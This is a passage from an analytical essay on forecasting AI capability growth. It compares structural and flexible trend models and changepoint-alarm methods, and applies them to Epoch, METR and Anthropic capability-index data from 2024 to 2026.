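Here γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon for each 1% increase in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons.

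For example, the paper estimates γ at 0.454 and cites 0.95 for λ/β. The multiplier is then 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.885. If compute grows 4× a year, the time horizon grows 4^0.885 = 3.4× a year and doubles about every seven months. If compute growth falls to 2× a year, which is half as fast on a log scale, the doubling time becomes about 14 months.

The paper uses two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. It estimates most of their time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the groups, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. But gains seem to level off among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

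OpenAI's own spending projections imply that compute growth will slow around 2028. Under those projections, the model predicts that AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If γ declines as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

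The forecast assumes that compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. Adding human researchers makes little difference, since even if their number keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that did the researchers' work would be a much larger departure from the model.

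Recent data are already hard to reconcile with the model. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. The model could explain that difference only if compute growth had risen from about 4× a year to about 8×, but Epoch's estimate for OpenAI stayed at about 4×. Measurement error may account for some of the faster growth, but the rise of reasoning models is also a plausible cause, and the model's equations leave it out.

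### Wrong forms, changed behaviour and missing causes

More data can't correct a model with the wrong form. Better measurements of hardware and algorithmic progress would narrow the 6.1-to-14.2-month interval for the longest worthwhile training run, but the interval would still be wrong for some developers. The formula assumes that developers buy their chips and optimise for a deadline. Sevilla and colleagues expect it not to apply to a developer who rents a small fraction of the available chips, because that developer can wait and then train briefly on many more of them.

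The constants can also change when people change their behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one government policy could fail under another, because people would adjust to the new policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to the duration limit, for example, which depends on whether developers can add new chips during a run. In the 2022 analysis, the best duration is 10.2 months if they can and 6.5 months if they can't, because rising budgets then give them a reason to wait.

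The lead-time model has the same weakness, because it assumes investors wait for returns. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes lenders who did not wait. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in early 2026. Broadcom and Google, which benefit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop.

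With such guarantees, developers can start on a larger cluster before the previous one has proved profitable. Each tenfold increase could therefore add fewer years, even though a chip factory takes as long to build as before. A forecast of a shortage can itself give developers a reason to order early.

Fixed structural models can also fail because they leave out a cause. A forecast that assumed steady growth in pretraining compute would have missed both the gains from reasoning models and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Models can also leave out delays. Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizons respond to compute immediately, but one commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. If so, someone who checked the model in 2030 could wrongly conclude that compute doesn't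 matter.

### When a failed forecast is informative

The best argument for fixed models is that their errors help show which assumptions may be wrong. If spending grows 3× a year instead of the predicted 2.2×, an adaptive learner raises its slope and the error disappears. In the lead-time model the error remains, which gives an analyst reason to re-examine particular assumptions, such as how investors behave. The analyst can check these against loan agreements and construction times without waiting for more AI models.

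The identity helps locate errors in the same way. If a developer's training compute is half the forecast, at least one of chips, speed, utilisation or duration must have fallen short. A shorter run might be a choice the developer can reverse in the next model, while a chip shortage could last for years.

This defence works only if the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. Epoch's interval for when training duration reaches its limit spans four years, and the forecast allows for developers adding chips to compensate. Steady compute growth in 2028 would not refute it, then, but a series of profitable 18-month training runs would count strongly against it. A forecaster should publish a prediction for each factor as well as the total, because errors in two factors can cancel out.

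### A formula with breaks built in

A fixed formula can also contain breaks. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a measure of performance, such as the error rate, and x is the scale, such as training compute or the amount of data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, and b sets the starting level. On a log-log chart of y − a, the line falls with slope c₀ well before the break and c₀ + c₁ well after it. The break is at scale d and is sharper when f is smaller. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with its own c, d and f.

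Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four earlier ones on a standard set of scaling experiments. It gave the most accurate extrapolations on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best formulas were most accurate on 14% and 10%. But the data used for fitting generally included the region around a break, so the comparison mostly tested how well the formula extends a curve once a break has begun to show.

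The formula can't locate a sharp break in advance because the bracket stays almost exactly 1 until x gets close to d. The table shows how much the break reduces y − a at different scales when c₁ is 1.

| Scale, relative to the break | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp break (f = 0.1) | 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 50% |
| Smooth break (f = 1) | 33% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 67% |

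If x is training compute and grows 5× a year, it reaches half the break's scale about five months before the break. At that point a sharp break has changed the result by one part in 10,000, which would be lost in the noise of any real benchmark. Many values of d would fit the data equally well, and so would a formula with no break. A smooth break affects the results noticeably much earlier.

Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the limits of extrapolation with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Although each data point averaged more than 1,000 training runs, their formula extrapolated accurately only when the data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, the data had to extend to 415 examples. They concluded that no existing method could extrapolate past another sharp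 break well beyond the data.

A frontier series is much less informative than these experiments because nobody can rerun the same year repeatedly. The formula needs six constants for one break and three more for each additional break. Caballero and colleagues forecast some GPT-3 tasks accurately from only seven model sizes, but found that many other tasks needed considerably more sizes.

Later work has tried to represent the uncertainty better. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best-fitting curve. A prior-data fitted network instead learns from many simulated datasets, drawn from a prior over plausible curves, and produces a range of forecasts. If the simulated curves contain breaks, the range can allow for a break that the real data haven't reached. The width of the range then depends on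 how often breaks occur in the simulations, and a frontier series with only one or two past breaks gives little basis for choosing that frequency.

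## Fixed and flexible curves compared on AI capability data

Very few studies have compared fixed and flexible forecasts on real AI data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most complete comparison. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and checked how well they predicted later models. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best forecasts on three measures, and a single straight line did best on the fourth.

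### Eight curves and four measures

Two of the measures are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the other two for the study. One combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses results from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

In the table, y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first model. The other letters are constants that Epoch estimated by least squares.

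| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| One line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines if BIC prefers them |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

The last five curves can only speed up or stay straight, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Time horizons are already expressed as logarithms, so an exponential curve in them means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

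Epoch tested the curves with expanding windows. It fitted each curve to the first few models, forecast the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. It measured the typical error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen in advance to treat six months as the main horizon. This test is much closer to real forecasting than cross-validation that predicts missing points in the middle of a record.

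Epoch also prepared four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, either by holding the record flat until the next one or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

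To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch ranked the curves again after dropping one model at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time in the daily versions. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 or fewer models, beating the winner once is enough. Epoch describes the check as approximate. It is more useful for identifying curves that are close to the winner than for proving that the winner is right.

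The winning pair of lines had a one-off jump between them, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast as the other. But several accelerating curves also forecast well on each of the three measures. The study is therefore strong evidence that growth on these measures has not been constant since 2023, but weak evidence for any particular shape or growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and developers haven't focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. However, the record has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The first training window ended in January 2025, four months after those models appeared, so every forecast in the test came after their arrival. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics,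 where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

### The winning curve needed outside knowledge

The reasoning split forecast better than the piecewise line because someone had sorted the models by type, whereas the software fitting the piecewise line had to locate a bend from the scores alone. This result favours structural knowledge, because knowing a cause helped more than being free to place a bend anywhere.

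But Epoch sorted the models in 2026, when the change was already obvious, so the test doesn't show that anyone would have detected the acceleration in time. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had to decide that the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, belonged on a new line, and couldn't have estimated its slope from two models released on the same day. The sorting also doesn't separate the effects of several changes, because developers began using more computing power at inference (when a model answers), more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months.

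A small version of the test gives some idea of how much hindsight matters. It fits three of the curves to the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, using only models that set a record on release, starting with GPT-4. One set of forecasts dates from the release of o1, the second reasoning model to set a record, and the other from the release of o3. Each entry is the typical error, in ECI points, for the three record-setting models released in the six months after the forecast date.

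| Forecast date | One line | Reasoning split | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | 6.7, too low | 4.8, too high | 5.2, too high |
| April 16, 2025 | 2.6, too low | 2.4, too high | 4.1, too high |

In December, the reasoning line was fitted to only two models and rose 23 points a year, far more than the 14 that Epoch later measured. By April, its slope had fallen to 16 points a year. But the single line had also become steeper by then, and its forecasts were almost as good as the reasoning line's.

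In December, BIC already strongly favoured joined lines with a bend, which the fit placed in late April 2024. The bend was easy to detect on these data, but the line after it rose 24 points a year, so the forecasts overshot. A short rolling window has the same problem.

Even this version is easier than forecasting in real time would have been, because the ECI didn't exist in 2024 and Epoch calculated these scores partly from benchmarks that came out later. BIC also penalizes extra parameters only lightly with seven models. The two windows contain only five different target models, because o3-pro falls in both, and five is far too few to rank the methods.

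### The comparison that is still missing

None of Epoch's eight curves is an adaptive learner in the usual sense. Epoch refitted them as data arrived but gave old observations full weight. The piecewise line comes closest to a penalised learner, because BIC penalises its bend. Epoch tested no trend filtering and no state-space learner, such as a local linear trend with a Kalman filter, so the study doesn't show whether a well-tuned Kalman filter would have beaten the reasoning split.

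No published study appears to compare adaptive or penalised learners with structural models on training compute or algorithmic progress. In related work, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn tested an AI series for a break but did not compare forecasting methods on it.

Poor data may be part of the reason. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of capability milestones but became an audit of the evidence. It found that few records connect a system's resources to its capability, that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale, and that repeated observations depend heavily on a few sources. A comparison on algorithmic progress would need compute, capability and a date for every model, and this is the data that is most lacking.

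### Why the 2024 acceleration has several dates and sizes

Epoch AI has published three descriptions of the 2024 acceleration, two in its analysis of data up to December 2025 and one in its September 2026 update.

| Series and method | Date | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, two joined lines | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Time horizon, two joined lines | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| ECI, separate lines by type of model | September 2024, when reasoning models appeared | 2.2 |

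The first gives the headline figure of a 90% acceleration, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The second gives a 40% acceleration. The third compares 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for the others (the ratio uses unrounded slopes).

Much of the difference between the April and September dates comes from the method. On September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other line. Two joined lines can't represent a jump. These two lines meet only if the steeper one is extended back to early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning models existed. A fit with joined lines can therefore show a sudden jump in September as a bend in the spring.

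Epoch's 90% interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models came out. This doesn't rule them out as the cause, because forcing the lines to join could by itself produce an interval that ends too early.

The October date is harder to attribute to the time-horizon measure itself, because another analyst got a different date from METR's data. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also fits a line with one bend to frontier models. The author refitted the bend a few thousand times, each time randomly removing 20% of the models. The median date was late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fell before mid-May. The two piecewise fits to METR's measure therefore put the bend about six months apart, about the same gap as between Epoch's dates for the two different measures.

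The post's author leaned towards reasoning models as the cause, although the bend came before o1-preview and several non-reasoning models were already on the steeper line. The author then fitted separate lines by type of model and found more evidence for this explanation. A commenter suggested that the cause could instead be heavy use of reinforcement learning, which people suspected in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model from June 2024, because it was so good at software engineering. If they were right, the cause may predate reasoning models.

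The size of the acceleration depends on where the data start. The time-horizon data in Epoch AI's analysis go back to GPT-2 in 2019. From GPT-2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 1.9 times a year. From there to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled 3.0 times a year, which gives a slope ratio of 1.6. Starting from GPT-4 instead lowers the earlier rate to 1.5 doublings a year and raises the ratio to 2.0. These estimates are rough because they use only the first and last models in each period.

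The ECI record before April 2024 isn't much like a straight line either. The best score rose by 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, to GPT-4, then by only 1.5 points over the next 13 months. The slope of 8.3 averages these fast and slow periods. On these figures, growth since April 2024 has been no faster than growth before GPT-4, and part of the "acceleration" is a recovery from the slow period. However, the early scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133.

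The September 2026 analysis avoids those scores by starting at GPT-4. Its line for ordinary models begins in the lull but continues to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is why its slope is 6 points a year rather than close to 1. The analysis also allows a jump in level, so the jump doesn't steepen the later slope. This may help explain why that slope is 14 rather than 15.5.

The case for a break in the longer ECI record is also weaker than the headline suggests. With 17 models, BIC favours the bend by 3.4 points. If the break date counted as three parameters, as in the stricter version Boldea and Hall discuss, BIC would favour the single line by about 2 points. Epoch did not compare the bend with smooth exponential growth in that analysis, but its later eight-curve study did.

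### Three forecasts checked against events

Ho and colleagues tested a fixed trend by deliberately cutting off the data at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and extending a straight line from there. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The line did not account for this change in how developers built models, but its forecasts were only slightly too low over the first year.

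The size of the error depends on which line is extrapolated, though. The paper's own break analysis estimates growth before April 2024 at 0.352 units a year on the original scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, so growth at that rate would have brought the record to about 2.2 by August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 2.65. The gap equals about eight months of progress at the newer rate, which few forecasters would consider small.

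The second forecast combined a long-run trend with a recent one. Ajeya Cotra, the METR forecaster whose January 2026 predictions soon looked too conservative, explained it in Planned Obsolescence. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

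The table extends Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to the end of 2026, using the doubling times that METR has estimated for different periods and task suites.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 207 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 40 hours |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 62 hours |
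| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 110 hours |

Cotra's median implies a doubling about every 174 days. The blend therefore stayed close to the slower trends, and the 80th percentile only matched the middle row. Putting substantial weight on the trend since 2024 would have required a much longer upper tail.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, while Cotra's median path implied 6.4 hours by then. The estimate's 95% interval started at 5.3 hours, so it didn't refute the forecast by itself. But Cotra also had other evidence that the forecast was too low. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Outside the suite, AI agents had written programs that would take people weeks or months, such as a web browser and a C compiler.

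Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, close to the bottom row of the table. We can't check this guess with METR's original suite, because its measurements became unreliable above 16 hours. Cotra responded to a possible break long before a test on the series could have confirmed one, but this meant making a large revision based partly on one very noisy estimate.

A straight line also matched a recent result. Epoch AI fitted its reasoning line to record-setting models up to June 2026. Extended to September, the line reaches between 165 and 166 points, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. A forecaster would have been wrong to infer a slowdown from July and August, when no model beat the June record and the best new models scored about two points below the line.

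### Could both measures share the same artefact?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both point to faster progress from 2024. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that they may share a distortion rather than provide independent evidence.

For the ECI, the objection concerns which abilities the benchmarks test. Around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models are unusually good. If the index came to depend more on such tests, the new models would rise faster on it even if their general abilities were growing at the old rate.

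Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so a given gain in the ECI moves their scores more. Without the penalty that Epoch uses to keep its estimates stable, they separated models about twice as sharply. The ECI allows for this by giving each benchmark its own slope. But it assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic S shape, and if that is wrong, the correction may be wrong too.

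For time horizons, the objection concerns the point where METR's task suite moves from short tasks to long ones. The shortest tasks are single steps that take a person seconds, while most of the longer ones need many steps in a row. Small gains in reliability matter more on long tasks. If a model has to get 20 steps right, raising its success rate per step from 95% to 98% raises its chance of finishing from 36% to 67%. Steady improvement could therefore make scores rise faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which would bend the fitted horizon upwards.

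The explanation also loosely fits the other two measures in Epoch's study. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no bend. The mathematics index includes one older benchmark that also separates models less sharply, and Lewis thinks the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. But Epoch's account, that developers trained hard on mathematics and coding and neglected WeirdML's setting, predicts much the same pattern.

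Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The benchmarks could have become sharper while abilities really accelerated, in which case the index would have handled both correctly. Older benchmarks might also look less sharp only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum. Lewis did not refit the ECI on older or newer benchmarks alone, reasoning that with so little data left, even a real bend might disappear.

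Two comments on an earlier critique, *How to game the METR plot*, bear on the time-horizon half of the argument. A METR employee writes that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the S-shaped curve, because a quite different curve gives it too. Another reader removed the shortest tasks and found that success fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 for the full suite, so the shortest tasks don't behave very differently from the rest in this respect. The relationship was much noisier without them, though. Both commenters defend exponential growth in general, but neither tests whether it sped up in 2024.

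Nguyen and Fithian provide a more direct check. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that task difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which should make horizons rise quickly through that range and more slowly afterwards. By METR's original estimates, the frontier was in that range from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 5 minutes, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, at 30. Horizons instead grew more slowly in that period than afterwards, so correcting for the distortion would make the later acceleration in ability larger. It would also make the period after GPT-4 look more like a standstill, which matches the lull in the ECI.

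That makes a pure artefact less likely, but the two measures are not independent. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its capability score with an R² of 0.85, so the second measure adds limited information to the first. Better evidence would come from a benchmark that was finished before 2024, covers more than mathematics and code, and is still too hard for current models to max out, though few benchmarks stay hard for that long.

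## Raising an alarm as new models appear

A forecaster can keep a running measure of how far new models depart from a forecast and raise an alarm when that measure crosses a set boundary. The forecast has to be fixed or slow to adapt, or it will adjust to the new trend and hide the break. The boundary is hard to set because the forecaster checks the measure against it every time a model comes out.

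### The cost of repeated looks

Suppose an analyst tests each of ten independent series for a break every quarter at the 5% level. That makes 40 tests a year. If every test uses fresh data and no trend has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

In practice, each test usually reuses the data from earlier quarters, so false alarms cluster in the same series. With a simple test of whether the average error is zero, four quarterly tests on a growing record produce at least one false alarm 12.6% of the time. Across ten such series, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is still 74%. An analyst who keeps testing a growing record at the same threshold will eventually find a break, even if the trend never changes.

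With Bonferroni's correction, the analyst would run each of the 40 tests at the 0.125% level, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3.23. The best-case delay for the capability index, calculated with the detection-delay formula, then rises from eight months to ten. That is a fairly small increase, but the correction only works if the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance.

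### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up forecast errors until the total crosses a boundary. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. To watch for an acceleration, the analyst updates the total after each observation:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the error of the old trend line's forecast, in standard deviations, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. Analysts usually set k to half the smallest shift worth detecting. The total S_t can't fall below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a boundary h. A second total with the signs reversed is used to detect a slowdown.

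The table applies this to made-up scores for the quarterly capability index, with k = 0.5, h = 4 and noise of 2 points. Growth rises from 8 to 15.5 points a year immediately after the fourth quarter.

| Quarter | Old line | Score | Error, in standard deviations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 103.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 104 | 101.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 106 | 108.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 108 | 108.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
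| 5 | 110 | 110.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 112 | 117.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 114 | 118.6 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

The alarm sounds in the seventh quarter, nine months after the break. A rule that required a single error of three standard deviations would not yet have triggered an alarm.

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, which with these settings is about 336 observations, or 84 years of quarterly data. The chance of at least one false alarm across ten series within a year would be roughly 11%, compared with 87% for the repeated tests. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any rule with the same false-alarm rate, provided that the change is a jump of known size. The proof doesn't cover a change of slope, which is the case forecasters care about most.

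All this assumes that the analyst knows the old line. If the analyst fits it to two years of quarterly data, the standard error of its slope is about 1 point a year. If the estimated slope is too low by that amount, the gap between the line and the data grows by an eighth of a standard deviation every quarter. Even without noise, the total then crosses the boundary after three years, which raises a false alarm. Shocks that never fade also cause false alarms.

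### Boundaries that allow unlimited looks

*Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) presents a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the analyst checks for a break. The method requires a historical period in which the trend was definitely stable.

In one version, the analyst forecasts each observation from a line fitted to all the earlier ones and divides the error by its standard deviation, including the part that comes from uncertainty about the line. The analyst adds up these errors from the start of the record. If the historical period supplies m errors and there are now n in total, a break is declared when the sum lies further from zero than

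√(n × [7.78 + ln(n/m)])

The constant 7.78 gives a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. The boundary widens slightly faster than the sum of random errors tends to wander, so a stable series will probably never cross it.

This method allows for uncertainty in the old line, but it detects breaks slowly. Suppose the capability index has three years of stable quarterly data. The first two observations are used to draw the first line, which leaves m = 10. In the seventh quarter after the break, the sum reaches an average of 13.3, above the boundary of 11.9. That is a delay of 21 months, about twice CUSUM's, partly because the line adapts to the new data and makes each new error smaller than the gap from the old trend. A break that comes long after monitoring began takes even longer to detect, because the boundary has widened by then. The 5% figure is also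 a large-sample result, and ten errors give only a rough estimate of the noise.

### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, replaced the boundary with a probability. Their method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value. When a model comes out, the analyst does the following:

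1. For each run length, forecast the new score using only the data since that break.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by how likely it made the actual score.
3. Move a fixed share of the total, called the hazard, to a run length of zero, and add one to all the others.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

The hazard is the chance of a break at any given step. If breaks come once every five years on average, the hazard for quarterly data is 5%. Suppose a new score is ten times as likely under a new trend as under the old one. The probability of a break then rises from 5% to 34%, and a second such score raises it to 84%. If breaks come only once every 20 years, the same two scores give probabilities of 11% and 56%.

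These probabilities are correct if the hazard and the forecasting models are correct, but the method doesn't guarantee any false-alarm rate. A short AI record also gives little basis for choosing the hazard. Forecasts from a new trend are very vague at first because there are no data to estimate it from, so a single score is unlikely to favour the new trend by a factor of ten unless the analyst already had a fairly definite idea of what it would look like.

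### Adaptive conformal intervals

A conformal interval uses the sizes of past forecast errors to set a range for the next observation. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that past and future errors behave alike, which fails after a break. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, fixed this by widening the interval after each miss and narrowing it after each hit:

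α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to build the current interval, and γ controls how quickly that rate adjusts. miss_t is 1 if the observation fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and a γ of 0.05, one miss changes a 90% interval into a 94.5% interval.

The method guarantees that the share of misses approaches the target over time for any data. With these settings, the gap after T observations is at most (0.9 + γ) / (γT). This bound is 1 percentage point after 1,900 observations but 95 percentage points after 20, so the guarantee is nearly useless for a frontier series. A single miss would also make the next interval infinitely wide, because the method would then require more coverage than any finite interval can provide. With 17 past errors and the usual correction for small samples, that limit is 17/18,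 or 94.4%.

Adaptive intervals are designed to widen until the misses stop, which also hides a break. An analyst who wants an alarm should record misses against a fixed interval. If a correct 90% interval has a 5% miss rate on each side, at least three of the next four models will land above it only about once in 2,000 times.

### Mythos Preview leaves the line

Anthropic began reporting a slope ratio in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document that describes the tests of the new model. The ratio is based on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Following Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fitted one line to its earlier record-setting models and another to the later ones.

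Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of later to earlier growth ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The ratio for Opus 4.6 is far higher because the later line covers only two months and includes only one new model, Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the later slope would have been half as steep.

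The card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, gives a simpler comparison. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

Whether a 5.8-point error is large depends on how widely models usually scatter around the line. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the error is 2.9 standard deviations. But a line fitted to eight models is uncertain, especially beyond its end, and allowing for that reduces the error to about 2.3 standard errors. A stable trend would produce an error of 5.8 points or more about 6% of the time, or well under 1% of the time if the standard deviation were 1 point. Mythos Preview's score was also unusually uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

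Anthropic sensibly checked for false alarms by recalculating the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had seemed like a break at the time. But there were only eight earlier models, so the check covers only a handful of dates, far too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Anthropic concluded that the bend was real but wasn't evidence that AI had doubled the pace of research. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who made the advances, who said AI hadn't helped much. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because testing ideas also requires compute. Any AI help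 in building Mythos Preview had come from older models, so the bend wasn't evidence of what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

Outsiders had other explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the most likely were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Others converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, which covers models from all developers, and found that the model appeared to be on trend. Todd proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend.

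### The alarm stays quiet

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line. In May, Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3), all on a smaller set of 11 evaluations. An analyst could reasonably have read both results as a return to the old trend.

Neither model changed the slope ratio, however, because Anthropic calculates it only from models that set a record. Under this rule, a model that falls back on the old trend line after a jump can't lower the ratio. A good argument for the rule is that the Opus models were probably smaller than Mythos Preview, and a trend should compare similar models. But the rule also means that the slope ratio can't correct a false alarm until another model sets a record.

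That record came with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found that it was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview, and concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate and not accelerating further. This describes a level shift rather than a change of slope.

A CUSUM would still have raised an alarm. Again assuming a scatter of 2 points, Mythos Preview would have raised the running total for record-setting models from zero to 2.4, and a second model equally far above the line would have raised it to 4.8, past the boundary of 4. The alarm would have been correct, because the old line was no longer giving good forecasts. But CUSUM doesn't distinguish a jump from a change of slope, and Anthropic needed to know whether the slope had changed. Two models after a possible break are too few to determine that, so the evidence for constant growth wasn't strong either.

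Anthropic kept to its conclusion for several months, and its card for Opus 5 again placed the model below the threshold for automated research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It also said it was less confident than before because models had begun to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

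The published estimates then rose. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speed-up at 1.5× or more about six weeks before METR's November report, and a Haiku model's system card put it at about 1.7×.

### METR's assessment

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and conducted about 15 interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. METR found that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

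The important new data came from three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July and the last in September or October. Their scores kept moving away from the old trend line, as expected after a change of slope but not after a one-off jump. An outside analyst running any of the alarms described above would not have had these scores, so their delay in detecting the change included the months that Anthropic kept its best models private.

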